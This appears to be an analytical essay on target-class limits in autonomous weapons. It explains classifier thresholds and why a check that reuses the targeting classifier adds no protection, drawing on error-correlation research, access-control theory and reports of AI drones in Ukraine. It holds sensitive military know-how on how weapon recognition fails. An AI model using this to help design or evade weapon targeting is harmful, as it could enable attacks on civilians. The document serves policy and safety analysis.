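# Target-class limits on autonomous weapons when the weapon's own classifier enforces them

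## What a target-class limit is and how a weapon applies it

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it finds and attacks targets without a further human decision on each one. Its authorization is the order or signed permission that lets it do this. An authorization can limit where and when the weapon may attack, how many strikes it may make, and what kind of object it may attack. A target-class limit is a limit on the kind of object, such as "only radar emitters" or "only armored vehicles". Many weapons would enforce it with the same recognition software that picks their targets.

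Suppose a commander authorizes a loitering munition to attack only radar emitters, inside a box twenty kilometers on a side, for the next two hours. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines a loitering munition as an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over targets, detect them with its sensors and crash into them. The commander sends this kind of weapon because they do not know which radars are in the box, where they are or when they will transmit.

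### From launch to strike

After launch the munition flies to the box and searches by stepping its receiver through the radio bands that radars use. Most of what the antenna picks up is noise. The software detects a signal when one rises far enough above the noise, but at that point the software has no information about what is transmitting. The next step is feature extraction, in which the software reduces the signal to a handful of measurements, such as its frequency, the length of each pulse, the gap between pulses and the timing of the beam's sweeps.

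Those measurements go to the classifier, the onboard software that assigns a detected object to a category. It compares them with its stored data on the target class and produces a score, which is higher the closer the match. It then compares the score with a threshold that someone set before the flight. If the score is at or above the threshold, the classifier labels the signal "radar emitter"; otherwise, the munition keeps searching. Once a signal has that label, and if the munition is still inside the box and within the two hours, the guidance software carries out the engagement by turning the aircraft toward the source and diving.

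The steps are the same when the sensor is a camera instead of a receiver. Detection picks out a patch of the image that may be a vehicle, the features are shapes, edges and textures, and the label might be "armored vehicle". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which sensors measure heat, light, shape, movement or electromagnetic signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings fit a generalized "target profile". The profile describes sensor conditions and can differ from the set of real objects the commander has in mind.

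The weapon applies the class limit at only one step in this sequence, when the classifier turns a score into a label. Search and detection work the same way for any authorized class, and in the basic version of the design, no later step examines the object again. If the classifier gives the authorized label to a hospital's generator or a weather station's radar, the guidance software treats it the same as an air-defense radar.

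Such automated sequences are decades old. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 to protect ships. It searches for, detects, evaluates and engages threats with no operator input during the cycle. But Phalanx and similar systems have mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and surroundings, which makes the labeling step far more important.

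### Who decides what, and when

Designers act first, well before any particular mission. The term covers everyone who helps determine the classifier's behavior by defining labels, collecting data, training and testing the software, setting thresholds or issuing updates. Some may work for a manufacturer and others for a ministry, and they need not know where the weapon will be used.

For each mission, the approving official, a commander or a civilian authority, decides what may be attacked, where and when, such as radars in a certain area during a two-hour period, and signs the approval. The operator then enters the area, times and target class into the weapon and launches it. With some weapons, the operator keeps watching after launch and can call off an attack, but with others the operator has no further role. In a small unit, the official and the operator may be the same person.

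A weapon's users do not choose the individual radar it attacks. According to Sari, the common working assumption is that people set the target category and the weapon finds members of it. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) write in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that, as a result, when users activate the weapon they do not know the specific target or the time and place at which force will be applied.

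The official's order uses the term "armored vehicle", and the operator's menu has a similar label. But the designers decided what that label covers when they chose which training examples to put under it and where to set the classifier's cut-off.

### Labels, scores and the two kinds of error

To build a classifier for armored vehicles, a designer first chooses a list of labels, such as "armored vehicle", "truck", "car" and "other". The designer then assembles a large set of labeled images, called training examples. A training program runs the images through a neural network (a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers) and repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the output usually matches the labels. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes systems trained on thousands of images to recognize categories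 such as "river", "military truck" or "person".

A trained network normally stores no images, only the numbers adjusted in training. An engineer can read the entries in a library of radar signatures but can't inspect a network in the same way to find out what it counts as an armored vehicle. Journalists and soldiers nonetheless often say that such a drone compares what it sees with a database. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the drone as comparing camera images with examples uploaded beforehand. He adds that it does not "understand" the situation as an operator does, which is true of any classifier.

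For each new image *x* the network produces a score *s*(*x*), usually between 0 and 1. The score measures resemblance to the training examples as the network has learned to measure it, and a score of 0.9 does not by itself mean a 90 percent chance that the object is an armored vehicle. The rule for the label is simple:

label *x* "armored vehicle" if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*

where *t* is the threshold. Two things can go wrong. A real armored vehicle can score below *t*, which is a miss. Something else can score at or above *t*, which is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of true members of the class that get the label, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-members that get it.

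Raising the threshold *t* lowers the false-alarm rate, but it also lowers the hit rate. In an invented example, a designer tests the classifier on 100 armored vehicles and 100 other vehicles. With *t* at 0.5, the classifier labels 95 of the armored vehicles and 12 of the others as armored, so the hit rate is 95 percent and the false-alarm rate is 12 percent. With *t* at 0.9, the hit rate falls to 70 percent and the false-alarm rate to 2 percent. As long as the scores of the two groups overlap, no setting of *t* eliminates both misses and false alarms.

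If the classifier misses a target, the munition flies past something it was authorized to attack and may run out of power. A false alarm breaches the authorization, because the munition attacks an object outside the authorized class. Whoever sets the classifier's threshold therefore decides how many wasted munitions to accept to prevent one breach, a number that an order naming the class in words doesn't specify.

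### Limits that need no recognition

Boulanin and colleagues group restrictions on target type with limits in time and space, as controls on how a weapon may be used. Bode and Watts instead treat target types and target profiles as part of the weapon's design, and limits of place and duration as part of the situation in which people use it. Their division fits the engineering better because the weapon checks the two kinds of limit by different means.

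A position receiver checks whether the weapon is inside the box, a clock checks the two hours and a counter checks the number of strikes. Each compares a measured quantity with a figure the operator entered, and none depends on what the object below is. They can fail, for example when jamming blocks a position receiver's signal or shifts its reading by kilometers. But a truck that looks like a tank doesn't affect the clock, and the official who writes "two hours" and the engineer who built the timer mean the same thing by it.

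An area limit can also depend on image software. Where jamming makes satellite navigation useless, some drones navigate by matching the ground below them to stored images. This matching is still easier to check than target recognition, because the terrain is known in advance and mostly doesn't move, and the operator can compare the planned route with a map.

None of these limits restricts what the weapon attacks once it is in the right place at the right time. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report of a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which a Ukrainian team sent ten quadcopters toward the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. The account comes from a drone manufacturer and describes a single trial, but it shows an authorization that specified a place and no target class. A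 target-class limit adds that restriction, and the weapon can apply it only by recognizing whether a target belongs to the class.

### Weapons that apply such limits

The standard example is Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). It belongs to the first generation of loitering munitions. Bode and Watts write that these date from the 1980s and early 1990s and served to suppress air defenses by striking radars that the attacker knew existed but whose exact position could change. Harpy's seeker homes in on radar transmissions. It is usually described as recognizing targets by comparing the signals it receives with a stored library of radar signatures.

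IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a two-page brochure, calls the weapon "fully autonomous", says it searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars, and refers to more than 40 years of operational experience. Elsewhere IAI advertises that a user can launch Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. The brochure mentions wide radio-frequency coverage but no signature library, and gives no error rates. In independent research, Bode and Watts found it uncertain whether any force had ever fielded Harpy in an autonomous mode.

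A classifier can identify radars more easily than vehicles on a road, because each radar broadcasts a regular signal that an engineer can describe with a few numbers. In October 2025 the ICRC wrote that militaries still generally used autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and nearly always with a person supervising, with landmines as a harmful exception. It also noted a trend toward more types of target and toward offensive loitering munitions.

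Most of the "AI drones" in the Russian-Ukrainian war were not autonomous weapons. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes software that lets a drone lock onto a target and fly the last few hundred meters alone. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes locking on to a pre-defined target, since a person has already chosen the object. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that such systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. That assessment predates the reports of mid-2026.

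Those reports mainly concern the Hornet, an American-designed attack drone that Ukraine flies against Russian supply routes. According to Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets*, it searches an allocated zone with a targeting camera while onboard software compares vehicles with a database. In the outlet's video, the marking on one target changes from "Manual" to "Unknown" to "Veh Arm", which the outlet reads as vehicle armor, before the drone strikes. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown of the defense publisher Janes said that the system had trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment and that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets toward a rough target area.

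These weapons seem to be in large-scale use, but there is less evidence about how much of the work their software does. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) gives that figure for three months and says that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but both claims come from one unnamed defense source. "Guidance and targeting" could mean anything from a full search by category to a lock-on at the end. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 article reposted by Modern Ghana, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, says that the Hornet can recognize a truck or an armored vehicle with no link to its pilot, but he too calls the precise role of AI unclear. The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, declined to comment to France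 24.

A source close to the company had told Janes (2026) in April that the company did not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. The source was talking about another of the company's drones, the Bumblebee, whose software proposes targets for a human operator to choose from. The Hornet can also send pictures back to its operator, so we can't tell from the footage whether the label led straight to the dive or a person pressed a button in between.

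The evidence for autonomy is stronger in a Russian case that involved far fewer drones. On July 6, 2026, a small Molniya drone killed three civilians near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Citing Ukrainian officers and the experts who examined the wreckage, Kramer reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) lists the evidence: the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, defenders picked up no radio signals from the group, and each recovered drone held a small commercial computer. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, and officials said its code showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognize.

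Nvidia, which makes the computers, confirmed the type of computer from photographs of two other drones. The rest of the account depends on one side in the war, and Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antenna is the most telling detail, because without a link no pilot could have picked out a propane tank on a screen. The deaths are not evidence of a labeling error, since the drone hit a wall on its way in. Even a class limit that worked correctly would not have protected the people at that gas station, because the target class was propane tanks.

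Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that his country is testing weapons that select their own targets in Crimea. A commander there could authorize such drones to attack armored vehicles on one stretch of highway for one night. The commander can check the place and time independently, but in flight the drone treats anything its classifier scores above a threshold as an armored vehicle. Since the target class depends on the classifier, it is unclear what the commander has limited by naming it.

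## What a limit adds when the same model chooses the target and checks it

Write *c*(*x*) for the label that the classifier gives an object *x*, and *y*(*x*) for what *x* really is. A drone searching a highway for armored vehicles selects *x* when *c*(*x*) = armored vehicle. The commander's limit concerns *y*(*x*), because the commander wants attacks on real armored vehicles and nothing else. But the drone's software has no access to *y*(*x*). It can only test whether *c*(*x*) = armored vehicle, and it has already selected *x* for meeting that condition. The check therefore passes every time:

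P(check passes | *x* selected, *y*(*x*)) = 1, whatever *y*(*x*) is

A test gives evidence about what an object is only if some kinds of object pass it more often than others. Once the drone has selected an object, the object always passes this test, whether it is a tank or a school bus, so passing doesn't change the odds that it is a tank.

The classifier in the earlier example labels 95 of 100 armored vehicles and 12 of 100 others as armored, so 95 of the 107 objects it selects, or 89 percent, are armored. If the software then applies the limit to the same labels, all 107 pass and the share stays at 89 percent. If it instead applied a second test with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, but whose errors were independent of the classifier's, about 90 of the armored vehicles and one or two of the others would pass, and the share would rise to about 98 percent.

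The limit still provides some protection. A weapon with no target class, like the quadcopters near Bakhmut, would attack all 100 of the other vehicles instead of 12. But the classifier provides that protection only once, when it selects the target. "Target recognition" and "restriction to authorized target types" are therefore the same safeguard on a weapon that enforces the limit with its own classifier, and listing them separately counts it twice.

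### What the limit does stop

The limit restricts what people and planning software can choose to attack, but it has no effect on the classifier's errors. Suppose two supply trucks of the same make are on a highway, and the crew of one has welded a steel cage over it to protect it from drones. The classifier labels the plain truck "truck" and the caged truck "armored vehicle".

The plain truck may still be an attractive target. Planning software on the drone might rank a load of fuel above an old tank. An operator who has found no tanks might want to use the munition before its battery runs out, or headquarters might have switched the mission from armor to supplies without getting a new authorization. In each case, the software that enforces the limit blocks the attack because the truck's label doesn't match the authorized class, and nothing else in the weapon would have prevented it.

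The drone can destroy the caged truck without anyone intending anything improper. The official signs a clear order, the operator enters it correctly, and the planning software follows it. Stricter wording wouldn't change the result, because the drone applies the order to the classifier's label. For the same reason, the drone would not attack a real tank that the classifier had labeled "truck".

Engineers who work on self-driving cars have the same problem. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) describe the usual safety arrangement, in which a simple program watches a complex one and overrides its unsafe choices. The Boeing 777 has a secondary controller of this kind, based on the control laws of the older 747. This arrangement assumes that the complex controller is the part most likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that in a car, perception is more complicated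 and error-prone than control, and the usual monitor takes the output of perception as given. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) makes the same point about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel and Mobileye proposed. A car can obey every rule about following distance and still hit a vehicle that its software never detected.

Military rule-checkers have the same gap. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes a set of rules of engagement (orders on when a force may use violence) for a language model that helps run a checkpoint. One rule bars operator instructions from overriding the others. This is a limit on intentions, and software can enforce it. Another rule requires the system to identify unknown vehicles or people before it escalates. Software can require an identification,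 but whether it is correct depends on the sensors and the recognition software.

The value of a target-class limit depends on where wrong attacks would probably come from. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes anti-radar, anti-tank and anti-ship weapons, already in use, that select the final target within parameters set in advance by designers or operators. Weapons like these do little planning, so the limit has little to constrain after launch, and recognition errors are the larger worry. The limit would matter more on a weapon whose planning software has learned its own ways to pursue a mission, because that software might select targets that nobody intended.

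### How separate the checker is from the chooser

Designers can make whatever checks a target more or less independent of the software that selects it. The useful measure of that independence is how often the checker is wrong about the same objects as the software.

The simplest check uses a second output from the same network, usually its score. The classifier might select a target at a score of 0.5 while the limit permits an attack only at 0.9. This is equivalent to setting the selection threshold at 0.9, and it still permits attacks on objects that the network misclassifies with a high score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested image models for Earth observation by discarding the least confident 10 percent of their predictions. The gain in accuracy shrank to zero as conditions moved further from the training data, and for the most overconfident models, accuracy fell. *What Does It Take to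 Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), whose tests included cancer images from a hospital system outside the training data, found that classifiers allowed to abstain became "over-confidently wrong" as conditions shifted.

A network computes its score from internal measurements that contain more information than the score does. Some differences between images change these measurements but not the score. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) test how typical the measurements are of the class the network picked. On images unlike the training data, their method matched or improved on the standard in 382 of 385 comparisons. But the score and the test both rely on the same network, so a truck whose internal measurements look typical of a tank will pass both.

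A second network trained on the same data sounds like a second opinion. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how much of one it is. If two observers are right on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of a set of images, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on a share

*e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

If the observed share is *o*, their error consistency is

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

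A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they err on exactly the same images. In one experiment, ten people and a range of standard networks classified 1,280 pictures that each combined one object's shape with another's surface texture. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 everyday categories.

κ is easier to understand as a probability. If each observer is right 75 percent of the time (an assumption for illustration), the chance that one is wrong about an image the other got wrong is 0.25 + 0.75κ. The three middle values of κ in the table come from Geirhos and colleagues, and the top and bottom rows follow from the definition of κ.

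| Pair of observers | κ | Chance that one is wrong when the other is |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 25% |
| A person and a standard network | 0.07 | 30% |
| Two people | 0.33 | 50% |
| Two networks of different design | 0.71 | 78% |
| Two copies of one network, same image | 1 | 100% |

The highest reported value, 0.79, was also for two networks from different design families. A second network would have caught few of the first one's mistakes on pictures this odd.

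Results on more ordinary scenes are better. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran detection software on 2,000 street images from a driving simulator. A single network was wrong on roughly 19 percent of objects, counting both misses and false detections. When they added a close relative from the same design family, both networks were wrong on 16 percent. When they instead added a network of a different design, both were wrong on 8 percent. With five different designs, all five were wrong on 4 percent, so no voting scheme could correct those errors.

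Some shared errors come from the labels. If designers labeled caged trucks as "armored vehicle", every network trained on those labels will learn to do the same. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which deals with software testing, calls this a common-mode failure, in which two products of one interpretation fail on the same inputs. Better networks may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they were more accurate. That result is for text and may not carry over to images.

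A different sensor can add more, because the conditions that impair a camera may not affect a radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which can blind a car's camera while its radar still measures distance. But the sensors stop being independent if, for instance, a software fault freezes or delays the data before the system combines them. Even another viewpoint helps. When Nagao and Machida gave one network images from five camera positions, the errors common to all five fell to about 10 percent.

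Keeping the second sensor's software simple also limits what it can check. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor that engineers can verify, steps in only when necessary and catches a wide range of dangers. They argue that a conventional monitor can't do all of this, because even telling snowflakes from obstacles takes sophisticated perception. Similarly, a simple heat sensor can check for a hot engine, but a bus has a hot engine too. A checker that can tell a bus from a tank needs its own classifier, which will also make errors.

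Radar emitters are an easier case. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that weapons designed to attack objects can often rely on very distinct markers of a type of platform. Harpy's seeker, for example, can't attack a truck that isn't emitting radar signals, however the software labels it. The sensor enforces the limit for objects that don't emit, so the classifier only has to distinguish one transmitter from another.

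Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks err on largely different images, which makes a person who looks at the picture the nearest thing to an independent check. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer networks and found that models trained on pictures together with text made the most consistently human-like errors, though no model matched people nearly as closely as people matched each other. If that gap narrows, networks will seem more sensible to their users, but a human check will catch fewer of the networks' mistakes.

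However, the person has to judge the picture. An operator who confirms a target because the box on the screen is marked "Veh Arm" has only repeated the classifier's output, *c*(*x*).

### What access control takes for granted

Computer security has an old, well-tested way to enforce a rule against people who may want to break it. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and it feared that a malicious user would take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what that user may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, most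 of which ran with the memory checks switched off.

Engineers can route every attack command through a target-class limit and lock the mission file against changes. Whether the limit is also small enough to test completely, as Anderson requires of a monitor, depends on whether it includes the network that labels targets. Comparing a label with the authorized class takes one line of code, but the network may hold millions of adjustable numbers, and no test can cover every image it might receive. A monitor that includes the network is therefore far too big to meet the requirement, while one that excludes it is reliable but only checks labels from a network that nobody has verified.

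Anderson's design also presupposes positive identification of all users at all times, which the report says other measures have to supply. Identifying a file is hardly a problem, because the computer keeps track of which file is which. No system keeps such a record for a vehicle on a highway, so the classifier has to work out what the vehicle is from a picture.

Newer systems often decide access by attributes instead of lists. NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2013), a draft from the US standards agency, describes authorization that depends on attributes of the user, the object and the requested operation. A hospital might let heart specialists open any record marked "cardiology". A target-class limit has the same form, because it lets the weapon attack any object with the attribute "armored vehicle".

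Even a flawless rule of this kind can give a wrong answer if an attribute is false, so someone has to vouch for the attributes. A later NIST guide covers their accuracy as well as their security, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In the hospital, the personnel office can confirm who is a heart specialist, and a clerk or doctor marked the record. On the highway, the only source for the attribute "armored vehicle" is the classifier, which has just selected the object on the same grounds.

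Digital signatures don't fill this gap. If the approving official signs the mission file, the weapon can verify that the order came from the holder of the official's key and that nobody has altered it since. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stronger version, requiring separate permission from each of several designated officers for certain engagements, so that one compromised component cannot authorize force. This is a good defense against a forged or rogue order, but several valid permissions to attack armored vehicles are not evidence that the caged truck is an armored vehicle.

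Jackson and colleagues suggest signing the sensor data as well, so that no program that handles it later can fake it. This comes close to proving that a road is clear. Each reading from a laser range-finder is physical evidence of an open line to the point where the beam reflected, and enough readings together rule out an obstacle above a certain size. It is hard to think of a similar set of readings that would prove that something is an armored vehicle. The classifier still mislabels the caged truck when the image is genuine and signed.

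### The soldier who uses the same eyes

A soldier ordered to shoot only at tanks also uses the same eyes to choose a target and to check it. If the soldier mistakes a truck for a tank, the order won't prevent the shot. The redundancy argument therefore seems too strong, because it would imply that any order naming a type of target adds as little for people as it does for drones.

The objection is right when the soldier looks only once. If *c*(*x*) stood for what the soldier believes, the check would still pass with probability 1. So if the order is worth more when a soldier carries it out, the reason must be something else soldiers do, or how their mistakes are distributed.

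A soldier who thinks they see a tank may notice children playing beside it, doubt their first judgment, and move to look from another angle, which gives them new data. Designers can build something similar by having a drone circle an object and classify it again, or hold off when the classifier's score is middling. It is hard to know when the drone should do this, because the score can stay high when the network is wrong about something unfamiliar. Soldiers are sometimes confidently wrong too, and under fire they may not look twice. Doubt gives them an advantage when a situation is strange and they have time to think, but much less of one in a sudden encounter.

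A soldier can also radio an officer, who may know that there are no tanks in that village. Someone other than the person who chose the target then checks it. But this depends more on the radio than on the soldier, since a drone with a working link can send its picture to an operator, while a soldier who is cut off has to decide alone. The contrast with soldiers is therefore strongest for weapons that attack without a link. However, jamming is one of the main reasons for building such weapons, and it may cut off the soldier's radio too.

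After mistaking a truck for a tank, a soldier can explain what made it look like one, and an officer can reply that the vehicles with cages are trucks. The soldier can apply that correction at once. A drone can store the image and the classifier's score, but an engineer can't tell from them what in the image produced the score, and a correction may require new training data and a new version of the software. People's explanations can be mistaken or self-serving, and they come too late to prevent the first error, so the soldier's advantage is only in how quickly the errors stop.

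The best-supported reply is that soldiers' errors differ from one another. In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, two people's errors overlapped far less than two networks' did, though still well beyond chance. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) found that people's errors coincided more as images became noisier, and that children erred on the same noisy images as adults. Xu and colleagues found that agreement drops sharply only when images are so degraded that people are guessing. All of these experiments used everyday objects in a laboratory, so they are at best a rough guide to the errors a platoon would make when looking at vehicles through smoke.

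A hundred drones with the same software version won't behave identically either, since each sees the truck from a different angle. But they share every weakness that training left in the network, so if the cage makes one of them label the truck "armored vehicle", many of the others will probably make the same mistake. In a platoon of soldiers, there is a fair chance that somebody will say it's a truck.

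## How a category such as "armored vehicle" becomes something a sensor can match

An anti-vehicle mine applies a target-class limit without software. Its only sensor is a pressure plate, and it explodes when something presses on the plate with more than about 150 kilograms. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British non-profit Article 36, uses mines to distinguish a weapon's target profile from its intended target set. The target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which the weapon applies force, and the intended target set is the real objects that someone means to attack. For this mine, the profile is a weight above about 150 kilograms, and the intended target set might be the enemy's trucks and tanks.

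A farmer's tractor matches the profile but is not an intended target. Moyes writes that a profile is "always only an approximation of intent", and that unintended results become more likely the longer a weapon operates and the more varied the objects it encounters.

The mine's designer chooses how rough the approximation is. In the podcast *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Moyes gives a lower figure for anti-vehicle mines, perhaps 30 or 50 kilograms or more. A person on foot won't normally set off a mine set to trigger at 150 kilograms, but most adults could set one off at 50. An order to mine a road against vehicles would be worded the same for either mine. Diplomats have argued about this boundary for years, because a sensitive fuze can bring an anti-vehicle mine's profile close to that of an anti-personnel mine, which explodes at about 10 kilograms.

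The authorized class can differ from both the set of objects that match the profile and the set of intended targets. Let *C* be the objects in the authorized class, *P* the objects that match the profile, and *I* the objects that the official means to attack. If the mine kills a person, it breaches its class limit, because the person is in *P* but outside *C*. If it destroys the tractor, it stays within the limit, because the tractor is a vehicle and so is in both *P* and *C*, even though it is outside *I*.

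### From a word to a threshold

A commander can read a mine's profile as a single number, but the profile of a classifier that recognizes armored vehicles is set by a series of choices, and the approving official makes only the first.

| Step | What someone decides | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Word in the order | To attack "armored vehicles" | The approving official |
| Label definition | Whether an armored ambulance or bulldozer counts | Engineers, perhaps with military advisers |
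| Training examples | Which models, seasons, angles and kinds of damage to include | The people who collect and label the images |
| Learned features | Which sensor and training method to use | Engineers, after which the training program settles the features |
| Threshold | How many misses to accept to avoid a false alarm | Engineers and testers, or the ministry that sets their requirements |

A label definition is the written rule for which images belong under a label. Governments have written careful definitions of weapon categories for arms control. The 1990 treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe defines a battle tank as a tracked armored fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 metric tons empty and carries a gun of at least 75 millimeters that can turn through 360 degrees (text on the website of the OSCE, a European security organization). An inspector can apply this definition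 by walking around the vehicle and checking its documents. Someone labeling drone images can see the tracks and perhaps the gun, but has to guess the weight from the vehicle's shape.

Governments in the same negotiations also disagreed about whether to define "combat aircraft" by capability or by mission, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The NATO states wanted to count any aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions. The Eastern states wanted to classify aircraft by mission, which would have excluded defensive interceptors and combat aircraft that they used as trainers. A camera can help apply a definition based on capability, because a gun is visible, but it is much less useful when the definition depends on mission. An armored ambulance, for example, differs from a troop carrier mainly in its mission.

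Once the designers have a definition, they have to turn it into examples. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, explains why examples can be less clear than a stated rule. A father can tell his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church, or he can take off his own hat and tell the boy to watch. If the boy only watches, he has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, how fast he moves, or whether he puts the hat under the seat. He can guess, because he knows roughly what adults care about in church.

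A training program learns whatever patterns help to separate the labeled images. If most of the armored vehicles in the collection stood in mud and most of the other vehicles on asphalt, mud may raise an image's score for "armored vehicle". The people who collect the images therefore help to set the target profile, even if they follow the label definition perfectly.

The choice of sensor limits what the network can learn. Moyes imagines designers who want a weapon to attack tanks and have it detect engine heat, which would also match a bus. If testers try the weapon only on armored vehicles, they learn whether it detects those vehicles but not what else it would attack. Moyes argues that they then have no basis for telling a commander that it attacks only armored vehicles.

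A target profile built by machine learning is even harder to test. Moyes notes that an object can set off a false alarm even when a person would see no resemblance to the target. In a later note, Article 36 proposed prohibiting weapons that use such profiles if commanders can't know the conditions under which the weapons will apply force.

The weapon then attacks if the network's score reaches a set threshold. Suppose the training images included no armored ambulances and the network gives an armored ambulance a score of 0.8. The weapon attacks it if the threshold is 0.5 and ignores it if the threshold is 0.9, although nobody may have thought about ambulances when choosing either number.

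### Hard cases for "armored vehicle"

An official who authorizes attacks on armored vehicles probably has in mind enemy tanks and troop carriers that are taking part in the fighting. Such a target has to be in the class, belong to the enemy, and be lawful to attack now. The classifier's label addresses only the first of these conditions.

| Object | In the class? | The enemy's? | Lawful to attack now? |
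|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank in combat | Yes | Yes | Normally yes |
| Armored military ambulance | Yes, by its build | Perhaps | No, while its crew does only medical work |
| Police or bank vehicle | Yes, if armor is the test | Usually civilian | Normally no |
| Armored engineering vehicle | Depends on the definition | Perhaps | Normally yes, if it is the enemy's |
| Tank captured from the enemy | Yes | No longer | It is now a friendly vehicle |
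| Burned-out tank | Yes, by its shape | It was | Usually no, since destroying it gains nothing |
| Tank whose crew is surrendering | Yes | Yes | No attack on the crew |

With the engineering vehicle, the error may be a missed target instead of a wrong attack. Armies build bridge-layers and mine-clearers on tank hulls, often without the tank's gun. Under a definition like the treaty's, a vehicle without the gun is not a battle tank, so a weapon limited to battle tanks would fly past it. But the official might want to destroy it more than any tank, because it opens the route for the rest of the column.

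Captured tanks are a problem because the two sides in a war often use the same equipment. Russia and Ukraine both have Soviet-designed T-72s, and each has captured tanks from the other. A network that recognizes T-72s perfectly still cannot distinguish one side's from the other's unless it also reads painted markings, which crews can change or mud can cover.

A heat sensor could help rule out the wreck, since a burned-out hull soon goes cold, but a working tank parked under trees all night also goes cold. If designers require a warm engine for a match, they protect anyone sheltering beside a wreck but give up many of the targets the official wants.

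Some proposals add an exception for the ambulance, so that the weapon attacks a vehicle with a certain heat-shape unless it also detects a red cross. Moyes objects that many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings are not always visible. He also argues that the exception reverses a legal presumption. An attacker must presume that objects are civilian without evidence to the contrary, whereas under this design people have to display the right sign to avoid attack. The commander also has to understand two profiles and how they interact, which makes the weapon's behavior harder to predict. Moyes thinks such exceptions may be manageable in simpler settings, such as a ship's missile defense that stops firing when a friendly aircraft would cross its line of fire.

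The exception could still save some ambulances. Moyes suggests a reasonable compromise in which designers include the exception but commanders estimate the risk to civilians as if it didn't work.

When a tank's crew surrenders, the classifier can still be right about everything it was designed to recognize. The object is an armored vehicle, it belongs to the enemy, and lawyers regard a tank as a military objective by its nature. But the crew may be climbing out with their hands up, and a label for a type of vehicle doesn't cover their behavior.

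### How a library tells one radar from another

Radar emitters seem easier to match, because a few measurements describe each radar's signal. An emitter library is a table with one or more entries for each type of radar. Each entry gives a range for every measurement and describes the scan pattern, or how the beam moves. A rotating search radar's beam sweeps past a receiver every few seconds, whereas a radar tracking an aircraft keeps its beam on the aircraft almost continuously.

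A signal matches an entry if every measurement falls within that entry's ranges. The invented figures below show how one signal can match two entries.

| Measurement | Air-defense search radar | Airport radar | Detected signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (gigahertz) | 2.7–3.1 | 2.7–2.9 | 2.8 |
| Pulse length (microseconds) | 0.8–6 | 0.9–1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gap between pulses (milliseconds) | 0.7–2 | 0.8–1.2 | 1.0 |
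| Time between sweeps (seconds) | 4–12 | 4.5–5.5 | 5 |

Library designers use ranges because the receiver's measurements contain errors and because many military radars have several modes. Crews also change frequency to avoid jamming, and armies keep some modes secret until a war starts. Wider ranges let the weapon recognize more radars that have switched to an unfamiliar mode, but they also match more civilian radars. Library updates can add newly observed modes, but they can't help the weapon distinguish between two radars that transmit in the same way.

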